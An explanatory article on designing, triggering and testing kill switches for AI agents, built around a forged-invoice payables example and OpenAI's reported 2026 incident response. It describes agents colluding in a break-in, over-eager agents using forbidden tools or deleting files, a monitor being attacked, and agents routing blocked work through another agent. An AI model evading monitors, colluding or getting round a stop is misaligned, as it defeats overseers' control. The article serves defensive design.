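A database transaction groups several changes so that they all take effect or none do. If someone kills the program before the transaction commits, the database discards the changes. This works well for a kill switch, but it covers only changes inside the database, so it can't undo a payment request already sent to a bank. A long transaction can also hold up other work by keeping records locked.

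*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes avoiding the locking problem by splitting a long job into a series of short transactions, with compensating transactions to counteract them. Either the whole series completes, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part that was done.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent approves the forged invoice, deducts £4,200 from a department's budget and sends the payment before the manager stops it. A saga undoes these steps in reverse order, first requesting a refund, then restoring the budget and cancelling the approval. The two internal reversals will probably succeed, but the bank may refuse to return the money, or the forger may already have withdrawn it.

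Compensations are also actions, so the stop can block them. If the agent has to send them, the gateway will refuse them because of the kill record, and the agent's revoked keys won't work. The company needs a separate recovery program with its own credentials to send them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives whoever controls the agent's environment the job of halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing the agent's effects.

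The system also has to know which actions it can't compensate for. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe a program that logs an agent's tool calls and compensates for them in reverse order. If the program can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which they call a simplifying assumption. It could therefore skip a sent email without reporting it. Nakrani, in *Incidents, Kill Switches, and Rollback*, recommends flagging irreversible actions for a person, which is safer.

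The best test of these methods is by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*. Their system puts a small adapter in front of each tool and treats its actions according to type:

- **Reversible**, such as a refundable booking: the action runs at once, and the system compensates for it if the task fails.
- **Bufferable**, such as a change to a local file: the system holds the change back and drops it if the task fails.
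- **Irreversible**, such as an email: the adapter holds the action and tells the agent that it is queued.

Atomix releases the held actions only when the task's list of actions is closed and no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. The researchers tested it on a workflow that ended in an email, running 100 trials for each of five kinds of failure that should have stopped the email.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
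| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone (saga) | 400 |
| Replay from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly marked as reversible or otherwise misclassified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed more code for each tool. None of the five failures was an operator's stop, although a task could be abandoned by the same route after a stop.

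Atomix's advantage was smaller in a test of recovery. On 30 simulated customer-service tasks in which 30% of calls hit a fault, it completed 57% without leaving unwanted effects behind. Replay from a checkpoint completed 53%, a statistical tie, and the other methods 7% or less. Atomix also controls only the calls that pass through its adapters, and the prototype runs as a single process. If a task ends in two irreversible actions, one may go through while the other fails.

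Few agent systems have anything comparable. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody has a full record of how it was before.
- Whoever is doing the recovery already has the authority to write that version back.
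- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A disclosure can't meet the last condition. If the agent emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the stranger still has them after the company deletes the message from its own system, and the company can only warn the supplier. Other actions fail the other conditions. A file deleted without a backup leaves no record to restore it from, and the company has no power to take back a payment once a forger has withdrawn the money.

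Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 agent tools and put 115 of them in the least reversible class. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the draft on only 75. He rated 67 as harder to reverse than the draft did, so the count of 115 may well be too low. For tools in this class, the company needs a delay or a person's approval before the action, since a stop can't help afterwards.

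### Hard stops, soft stops and a half-finished migration

Machine designers choose between an immediate (hard) stop and a gradual (soft) one using IEC 60204-1, a standard with three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for its robots, and each category has a rough equivalent for agents.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
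| 0 | Its power goes off immediately | Refuse every call and kill the processes |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled halt, and then its power goes off | Let specified work finish before a deadline, then kill the processes |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled halt, and its power stays on | Pause the loop but keep the process and its credentials |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency, but category 2 is only for changing the machine's operating mode. The same caution makes sense for agents, because a paused agent still has its keys and will start again if anything resumes the loop.

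A hard stop doesn't always stop things sooner. A machine without power may coast for a while, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until it has stopped. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a category 1 stop, in which the motors brake the machine and the power goes off after about one second. Calls an agent has already sent are much like the coasting machine, because they may continue after the agent is stopped.

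A database migration shows why a short, controlled halt can be better. Say an agent starts a script at 14:00:00 to convert 12,000 supplier records to a new account number format, at 200 records a second. At 14:00:45, when the script has converted 9,000 records, a manager orders a stop because the agent has been behaving oddly in another task.

An immediate halt leaves 3,000 records in the old format. A payment program built for the new format may reject or misread those account numbers. Rerunning the script from the start may convert the first 9,000 records twice. If the stop comes in the middle of a batch, staff may not know which records have changed. In a similar fault in Li's tests, a batch times out after writing half its rows, and the right response is to find the missing rows and write only those.

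A soft stop with a 30-second deadline would let the script finish at 14:01:00. If it hadn't finished by 14:01:15, the harness would kill it, and staff would keep payments off until someone had repaired the records. The deadline is needed because a stuck script could otherwise delay the stop forever.

The harness should stop querying the model at once, and during those 30 seconds the gateways should admit only the script's remaining changes. Otherwise a misled agent gets another half-minute to act. The bound *D* has to include this extra time for the migration, but every other call can have the usual shorter limit.

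If the migration itself is the problem, the manager should choose a hard stop, because letting it finish would spoil another 3,000 records. The forged batch also needs a hard stop, because it would otherwise keep paying the forger until the deadline. Nakrani recommends soft stops for rising error rates and suspicious behaviour, and hard stops for irreversible harm, data theft and runaway costs.

An even better approach is to write the migration so that a hard stop does little damage. The script can convert records in small transactions and save its position in the same transaction as each batch. A kill then loses the work on at most one batch, and a later run resumes after the last completed batch. If the payment program can read both formats, suppliers also get paid correctly until the migration is finished.

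Some laws require a system to halt in a "safe state". *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that whether an agent has reached one depends on what was stopped and what was preserved. The payables company could reasonably define a safe state as one in which no record is half-written, no program still holds a lock, and every call with an unknown outcome is on a list for staff to check.

### Restoring a stopped agent

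MuleSoft says its Restore button returns an agent to "the exact state it held before the freeze" without manual data repair. It argues that operators can therefore act on a suspicion, because a false alarm delays the agent by only a few seconds. This is probably true if the agent was reading invoices when someone quarantined it, because lifting the block lets it carry on.

Restoring a stopped session can repeat a payment if the stop came before the harness saved the result. Suppose a £4,200 payment goes through at 14:00:01 and a hard stop ends the session at 14:00:02. At 14:10 the manager restores the session exactly as it was. The history contains a request to pay but no result, so the agent pays the £4,200 again. MuleSoft can restore access, but it can't make the bank's records match the agent's history.

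*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which is data and can always be rolled back, from the outside world, which can be rolled back only in part.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money at a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect duplicates. They then restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent repeated the transfer in all ten trials, but never did so in ten trials without a restore. The bank didn't detect the duplicates because the model wrote a new reference number each time.

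An idempotency key therefore gives no protection after a restore if the model generates it. The harness should build the key from fixed data, such as the invoice number in the company's own records. A second attempt to pay the same invoice will then have the same key, whatever the model writes.

Restoring an agent can also let it reuse a single-use approval. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point just after it had received such an approval, and the agent then used it again for a different action. This worked in both attempts when the service checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals. The researchers propose logging irreversible calls and having a language model compare new calls with the log after a restore. They haven't built this, and a model could misjudge the comparison, so ordinary code should do the check wherever a fixed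 key or a list is enough.

Restoring data can also destroy other people's work. If a clerk corrects a supplier's address at 14:05 and staff then restore the records from a 14:00 copy, her correction disappears. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased later edits. Merging the versions preserved edits made to separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved.

Even a perfect copy of the agent's state may be the wrong thing to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a technically consistent snapshot can contain an outdated plan or a document that has failed a check. In the printing firm's session, the snapshot contains the forged invoice and a plan to pay it.

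Gulf News advises checking unfinished transactions before restarting. For the payables company, this means waiting long enough for late calls to appear, looking up every call on the list of unknown outcomes, and adding the results to the session's history before the agent resumes. If the history contains a forgery, staff should leave that session stopped and start a new one with only the genuine invoices.

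## Who gives the order: people, alerts and automatic triggers

The payment gateway's promised 17 seconds start when the manager orders a stop. The agent may have been doing harm for hours by then, because somebody or something first has to notice the problem and then decide to act:

*total delay* = *detection* + *decision* + *cut-off*

The forged batch sends a £4,200 payment every ten seconds. If staff take five minutes to notice, the manager takes ten minutes to decide and the gateway takes 17 seconds to start refusing payments, the company loses 30 payments, then 60, then up to two more, worth up to £386,400 in all. A switch that worked instantly would save at most £8,400 of that, while halving the manager's decision time would save £126,000.

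A faster switch makes little difference when it takes hours to detect a problem and decide to stop the agents. On 19 July 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about the company's agents at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI has since built a switch that works within 35 seconds. If staff had used it that day and given the order at the same time, the switch would have accounted for less than 0.2% of the delay after the alert.

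### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers had this problem long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American broker, began flooding the stock exchanges with unwanted orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later penalised the firm and described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

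The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers, and the old code on that server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

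The first warnings were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent staff from 8:01 am, an hour and a half before trading opened. They named the router and the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

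Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so it went on trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then developed the same fault. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They would have done better to disconnect the router before looking for the fault. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had them for some of one trading group's strategies.

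### A person, a limit or a detector

| Trigger | What sets off the stop | What it misses | When it stops harmless work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual order | A person who has noticed a problem | Whatever happens while nobody is looking | When the person misreads the situation |
| Fixed limit | A count that passes a set number | Harm that stays under the limit | On unusually busy days |
| Model-based detector | A model's judgement that something looks wrong | Harm that looks normal | When harmless work looks odd |

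Many products leave the order to a person. For example, an authorised administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's kill switch, according to TechRadar. A person can consider facts that no rule covers, such as a phone call from the printing firm saying it hasn't changed banks. But people are slow to respond, especially at night, when most of them are asleep.

A fixed limit needs no decision at the time because somebody set it in advance. If the gateway refuses any payment beyond the 20th in five minutes, it stops the forged batch after £84,000 has been paid, without waking anyone. It would also stop an honest month-end batch, and it would never catch a forger who sends one invoice a day. The circuit breaker is a limit of this kind that counts errors.

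ServiceNow uses the name "kill switch" for a fixed limit that has a different purpose from the AI Kill Switch it demonstrated in May. Its customers can write rules, called triggers, that start an agent automatically, for example whenever a record changes. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a check for badly written triggers, which can make an agent work on the same record repeatedly at the customer's expense.

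By default, a start rule counts as runaway if it fires five times in 24 hours on each of 25 records. A daily job checks for such rules. It sends warnings on the first two days, and on the third it can disable the rule if an administrator has turned on enforcement. By default, it only sends warnings. The rule will have started at least 375 conversations by the third day. A rule that fires four times a day on each of 10,000 records would start 40,000 conversations a day without reaching the limit.

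These settings are reasonable for controlling costs, and customers can tighten them, but the job still runs only once a day. They would be no use against forged invoices, where £4,200 can be lost in a single conversation. The gateway should count each payment before allowing it.

Some products trigger a stop based on a measure less certain than a count. According to TechRadar, Trust3 AI's kill switch can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. If a model calculates the score, the model's mistakes can stop a safe agent or leave an unsafe one running.

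A model-based detector can catch a forger who stays under every limit, because it assesses what the agent is doing and why, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Axios reports that Anthropic tested an AI monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never. Running it repeatedly would therefore help only with the 12 it sometimes caught.

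### A hundred needless stops a day

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and only one is harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

- Needless stops: 9,999 × 1% ≈ 100 a day
- Correct stops: 1 × 90% = 0.9 a day

Only about one stop in 112 is correct, and the detector still misses a harmful session every ten days on average. Most of the stops are wrong because harmful sessions are so rare. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

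Checking more often can make this worse. If the detector judges each of a session's 50 tool calls separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag almost 40% of harmless sessions, or nearly 4,000 a day. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, but the number of false alarms would still be large.

The company could raise the detector's threshold or add a second check that runs only on flagged sessions. The figures below are made up but show the usual trade-off.

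| Arrangement | Needless stops a day | Harmful sessions caught | Stops that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original detector | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| A higher threshold, which flags 0.1% of harmless sessions | 10 | 60% | 6% |
| A second check, which confirms 90% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones | 5 | 81% | 14% |

OpenAI checks its research models in stages. Classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The second stage helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag a legitimate invoice, the second check won't prevent a mistaken stop.

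Even with a second check, most stops in this example are needless, so each one has to be cheap. The original detector causes 111 needless stops for every useful one. If pausing a single session costs £5 of a clerk's time, those 111 stops cost £555, far less than one forged invoice would. If each alarm stopped the whole agent and cost £2,000 in late work, the same 111 stops would cost £222,000. The agent would also stop about every 14 minutes, and if restarting it took 15 minutes, it would hardly run at all.

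An automatic trigger should therefore usually pause one session and make it easy to resume. OpenAI describes such a monitor for models that work on long tasks. It evaluates the whole run rather than single actions, and it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Asking users spreads the 100 daily checks over 100 people. But a clerk who believes the forged invoice will tell the agent to carry on, so someone other than the user should review a pause over a payment.

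Lifting a pause can also do damage. OpenAI reports an outage that began after a protective circuit breaker paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models. Other software kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once, took several model servers out of service and caused about 30 minutes of disruption. A company that has paused many sessions should release them gradually and check that each one's information is still current.

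### What OpenAI stopped in June and July 2026

The decisions about whether to stop agents in the Hugging Face incident are unusually well documented. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that another internal team had noticed some of the same behaviour a month earlier.

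On 5 July, after an outage in a service the agents were using, responders found a serious compromise. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know how much the agents were communicating with each other, although responders on 27 June had seen signs of it. Whoever approved the restart may not have known either.

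After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI stopped progressively more.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 July | Active runs of the evaluation, from 17:37 UTC | New runs could still start in places |
| 20 July | All new runs of the evaluation | Other work with the same models |
| 23 July | All work with the main model's family, according to internal reports | At least one checkpoint, a saved version of a model |
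| 25 July | All training and use of the main model and of models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
| 29 July | That checkpoint, which had been getting little traffic | |

The last shutdown came ten days after the alert and six days after staff reported that the whole family was shut down. A rarely used model is harder to find than a busy one because it may not be on anybody's list. The payables company could have the same trouble with a scheduled run that somebody set up and forgot.

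OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, which happened during later runs. But a rule that halted all similar evaluations until someone had explained the June alert might well have prevented it.

### Thirty minutes to decide and 35 seconds to act

OpenAI's new rule sets two 30-minute limits, according to the technical report, although Axios and CyberScoop appeared to disagree about what the 30 minutes covered. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor surfacing a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In August, OpenAI said that monitoring was compulsory for reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and for evaluations, if they involved tools and a model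 at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless somebody finds a good reason to continue. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The responders had confirmed that agents were behind the activity, so they could hardly have called the alert a false alarm.

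OpenAI says that its current monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. A page isn't enough by itself, because the staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue.

In the technical report, OpenAI also promised tools for halting evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or evaluation type. A responder could then stop every run of one evaluation without finding each run separately. The company was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't answer. Axios quotes OpenAI's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

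According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its automatic shutdown failed in September, and resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI stops jobs through a system called Control Room. Control Room gives each job an identifier, which the job sends with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitor sends its identifier to Control Room, which denies the job's later requests. Control Room fails closed, so requests are also denied if it breaks down. OpenAI doesn't rely on the job's own code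 to enforce the stop, because research code varies too much and changes too often.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, as at the payables company's gateways. OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. But if notification and decision each take their full 30 minutes, the stop comes after an hour and 35 seconds, so a faster Control Room would shorten the total by less than 1%. A monitor that orders the stop without waiting for a person could save most of the hour.

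CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that the program may keep running after it loses access to the model, as the batch script would. It also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of false alarms. Without that count, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how far to trust the monitor to order a stop.

### Who has the authority

At many companies it isn't clear who may order a stop. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should trigger the kill switch when an agent is part of purchased software. OpenAI plans to decide in advance who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

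JetStream's kill switch links each agent to a named owner. This helps staff find someone who understands the agent, but the owner may be on a plane. If the night operator needs 20 minutes to reach a manager, the batch script sends another 120 payments, worth £504,000. The company should let whoever is on call stop any agent or tool that can move money, and tell the owner afterwards.

An operator also has to feel safe using that authority. Most stops made on weak suspicion will turn out to be unnecessary, so an operator who expects to be blamed for them will wait for more evidence. The company should state in writing that it won't punish anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith.

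The vendor of a purchased agent may be the first to see that an attack is affecting many customers, while the customer knows which payments are urgent. A sensible contract would let either stop the agent. If the vendor stopped it over a security flaw, both should have to agree to restart it.

### How people can misuse a kill switch

Anyone who can stop an agent can misuse that power to halt its work. A dishonest employee could stop a fraud-checking agent just before sending a false invoice. A vendor could stop a customer's agents to gain an advantage in a contract dispute. Help Net Security reports that JetStream records each action with a timestamp, so a company can show who stopped an agent and why. Such a record deters employees more than outsiders, because employees can lose their jobs.

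Outsiders can stop an agent without access to the kill switch if they can set off the switch's trigger. Somebody who wants to delay the company's payments could send in 200 invoices full of suspicious wording, and a sensitive detector would pause 200 sessions. If staff can review 100 alarms a day, a real one may have to wait until the next day. Many small genuine invoices could also use up a payment limit.

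A better defence than capping the number of automatic stops is to keep each one narrow, review sessions that can move money before other sessions, and call a person when alarms suddenly increase. An attacker could use up a cap and then send the real forgery. For any stop broader than a session, the company could require either a person's order or a fixed limit that outsiders can't easily reach.

Attackers can also try to stop the trigger from firing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios. An agent that gains control of its monitor doesn't have to defeat the kill switch, because the monitor will never trigger it. The monitor should therefore send a regular signal to a separate system, and the company should treat a missing signal as an alarm.

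### Finding the right agent, and steering instead of stopping

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that vendors of kill switches are concentrating on the easier problem. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he says the harder problem is knowing when to stop an agent, identifying the right one in time, and proving afterwards what it did.

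Knight's unread e-mails and the false-alarm figures support him. But stopping can also be hard, as OpenAI found in September. In June, its staff knew which evaluation was causing the problem and decided not to stop it.

A company can also act before it knows which agent is responsible. If forged payments are going out and any of three agents could be sending them, the manager can stop the payment tool for all three and then search the logs. This disrupts more work than stopping only the responsible agent, but the company can restore the tool for the other two as soon as it has cleared them.

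Check Point, another security company, accepts that every agent needs a kill switch but thinks it should be a last resort. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, Check Point says a hijacked agent must be stopped immediately and automatically, because people can't react fast enough. More often, the company says, the problem is an agent that pursues its task too persistently and uses a forbidden tool or deletes files when something blocks it.

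For these over-eager agents, Check Point recommends steering, in which software compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, and blocks dangerous ones while offering a safe alternative. Stopping the agent would also end its useful work, and Check Point warns that users will find ways round a control that interrupts them too often. In Check Point's own research experiments, which did not test a commercial product, blocking with an alternative prevented about as many attacks as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection.

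With 100 false alarms a day, steering is attractive because a needless suggestion disrupts work less than a needless stop. But a person or a program has to judge whether an action fits the task, and can be wrong in the same ways as a detector. The two kinds of trouble can also look the same at first. An agent that tries to change the printing firm's bank details may be following a forger's instructions or going too far in tidying up a record.

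The gateway can refuse the change without knowing whether it was a harmless mistake. If it was, telling the agent to ask the clerk may be enough. If the agent tries again by another route, or nobody can undo the action, the company should pause the session and have a person look at it.

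## Testing that a stop works, and what laws require

A company can test a stop before it needs one, but few do. ITPro reports a survey by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Some of them may have untested switches that work, but Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* reports that several security chiefs learned only through a test that some of their AI services couldn't stop immediately, and that staff had to isolate them in a series of steps.

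### A test for each scope

To test a stop, staff start a stream of harmless actions, order the stop, and count how many actions still reach the resource (the payment service or database that carries them out). The payables company could use one-penny payments to an account it owns. Each payment's reference contains the session's identifier and a serial number, such as 17/2-0043, so staff can trace it to the loop that sent it.

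| Stop to test | What sends the marked actions | What must cease | What must carry on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Session 17 | The main loop, both sub-agents, a queued job and a run scheduled for a few minutes later | Every payment marked 17 | Payments from session 18 |
| The accounts-payable agent | Several sessions, one more opened after the order, and a script with a copy of the agent's token | All the agent's payments and record changes | Payments by the expenses and refunds agents |
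| The payment tool | All three agents, the sandbox script and any fallback tool | Every payment | Reading invoices and changing supplier records |

Without the last column, a stop that halted the whole company would pass the test. If session 18's payments disappear too, either the stop was too broad or the payment service failed, in which case the trial doesn't count.

For most of these trials, staff should replace the real model with a short program that keeps requesting payments whatever reply it gets. A real model may give up after one refusal, and the payment records look the same whether the agent has given up or the gateway is blocking it. A few more trials with the real model can then reveal workarounds that the program wouldn't attempt, such as using the database client. Staff should also run the test once with the gateway's check switched off, to confirm that the test doesn't still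 report a successful stop.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a similar exercise for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several simulated changes, including a pending notice to a vendor and a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Staff then check the queued actions, credentials, delegated tasks and logs. In Tsipursky's second test, the agent has to summarise a document that contains a false instruction. Staff could adapt this for a kill switch by planting an invoice with a false note that an administrator has lifted the stop, then confirming that the gateway still blocks payments.

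### Why the count must come from the resource

The dashboard that sent the order can show that it sent the order and which gateways confirmed it, but it can't show payments on an unregistered route. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical example from military logistics. An operator suspends a system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

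Suppose that in a trial on session 17, three loops each send one marked payment per second, and the manager orders the stop at 14:00:00. The dashboard shows "stopped" at 14:00:01. The payment service's records show 12 more payments in the first four seconds, which is within the promised 17 seconds. But they also show one payment at 14:06, from a queued job that used a route without a check, so the stop failed despite what the dashboard showed.

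The two systems' clocks may disagree, so the test program can use its own login to send the payment service a marked entry as it gives the order. The order and the payments then appear in one set of records, timed by one clock.

Staff should count again after the longest time a request can stay in flight, and once more after the queue has discarded its failed jobs. If the queue keeps those jobs for a week, the trial must run for at least a week.

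The count at the payment service will also be zero if the gateway blocks every payment, even though 42 loops are still running and using tokens. Staff therefore also need the list of running processes and the model provider's usage records.

### Faults to cause on purpose

A stop that works when the system is running normally may fail during an outage, so engineers test it while deliberately breaking parts of the system, a method called fault injection.

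| Fault | How to cause it | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control store out of reach | Block the payment gateway's connection to the store, then order a stop | Payments cease within 17 seconds |
| Stale cache | Restart a gateway with yesterday's kill records on its disk | The gateway fetches the current list before it admits anything |
| Hung call | Have a test payment service accept a request and never reply | The session ends anyway, nothing resends the request, and the request appears on the list of unknown outcomes |
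| Sub-agent started mid-stop | Hold the harness for five seconds between its check for a kill record and the start of 17/2/1 | The sub-agent exits, and the gateway refuses any call it makes |
| Automatic restart | Kill the container and leave its controller running | Each replacement exits before it loads the session |
| Expired operator login | Give the order from a browser left open overnight | The manager sees at once that the order failed, and has another way to give it |

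In the expired-login test, the clock should start when the manager first presses the button. If she takes four minutes to find her phone and log in again, the batch script sends 24 payments totalling £100,800 in that time, even though every gateway later meets its deadline.

Some of these faults would disrupt real work. Blocking the store, for example, makes the payment gateway refuse everybody's payments, so staff should run most trials on a copy of the system and repeat a few on the live one at a quiet hour. The live trials are necessary because the copy may have different settings and won't have the routes that people added to the live system and then forgot.

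### What to report, and how many trials are enough

The results should give the median and worst cut-off times, the settling time, and the number of actions that any enforcement point allowed after the deadline. That last number must be zero. A test payment service that completes payments instantly will make the settling time look far shorter than it would be with a real bank.

The timing of the orders affects the results because the payment gateway polls for kill records only every five seconds. If a script always gives the order at the same point in this cycle, 300 trials will measure the same case 300 times. Staff should give most orders at random moments and some immediately after a poll.

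A kill switch that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If a stop fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A switch that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So after 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For larger *n*, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

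| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If each stop has a 1% chance of failing, a company that orders one stop a week has a 41% chance of at least one failure in a year.

The figure holds only for the conditions of the test. If staff divide 300 trials equally among the six faults, each fault gets only 50 trials, and its failure rate could still be 5.8%. Trials that share a cause of failure aren't independent. If the gateway keeps the same healthy connection open all afternoon, 300 successes are little evidence of what happens when that connection drops.

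By the same arithmetic, the slowest of 300 stops supports the claim that at least 99% of stops under those conditions would be as fast, but a later stop could still take longer. The promised limit of 17 seconds is based on the gateway's settings, so if the gateway admits a payment at 18 seconds in any trial, staff should look for the mistake instead of averaging that result with the others.

### Checking every order of events

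A test covers only the order of events that happens to occur. In model checking, engineers write a simplified description of the stop procedure, and a program checks every possible order of its steps for any that break a stated rule. The "model" is this description, not the language model.

A sub-agent that starts during a stop can survive it. The harness checks for a kill record, starts the sub-agent and adds it to the list of running work. Meanwhile, the stop program writes the kill record, reads the list once and kills whatever it found. These two sets of three steps can interleave in 20 ways. The sub-agent survives in seven of them, because the harness checks before the stop program writes the kill record and adds the sub-agent after the stop program has read the list.

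| Design | Possible orders | Orders in which the sub-agent survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check, start, then list | 20 | 7 |
| Check and list in one transaction, then start | 10 | 1 |
| The same, and the sub-agent checks again as it starts | 10 | 0 |

The second design fails in only one order of events, when the stop program tries to kill a sub-agent that is on the list but hasn't started. The kill does nothing, and the sub-agent starts a moment later. Thousands of ordinary tests could miss this failure, but a model checker would find it almost immediately and print the steps that led to it.

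Real procedures have far more possible orders of events, because messages get lost and gateways restart. Amazon's engineers reported in 2015 that a model checker had found a design fault in the DynamoDB database that could lose data, and that the shortest sequence leading to it took 35 steps. The number of combinations grows so fast that engineers usually check a small version of the system, perhaps with two gateways and three sub-agents, which is often enough to expose a flawed design.

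Model checking can't find a fault in anything the engineers left out of their description. If they assume perfect clocks, or omit the second route to the payment service, the checker will pass a procedure that fails in practice. It also doesn't examine the code, so it can't catch a programmer's mistake in implementing a correct design. Fault injection can catch both kinds of mistake, so the company needs it as well as model checking.

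### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access any system. The organisation must run the drill while agents are working as a team. METR found that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing those agents one at a time could have missed what they did together.

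According to the article, organisations should be sure that agents "will obey an order to stop" before giving them access. Obedience is the wrong standard for a kill switch, but the drill applies a better one by testing whether the agent has lost its access.

When agents work in a group, one can pick up work that another has been stopped from doing. Suppose the manager stops the accounts-payable agent while the purchasing agent is waiting for it to pay the printing firm. The purchasing agent sees that the invoice is unpaid and asks the refunds agent to pay it. The forger still gets £4,200, even though every gateway applies the kill record correctly. Staff running a drill should therefore search the payment records for the marked invoice as well as the stopped agent's label.

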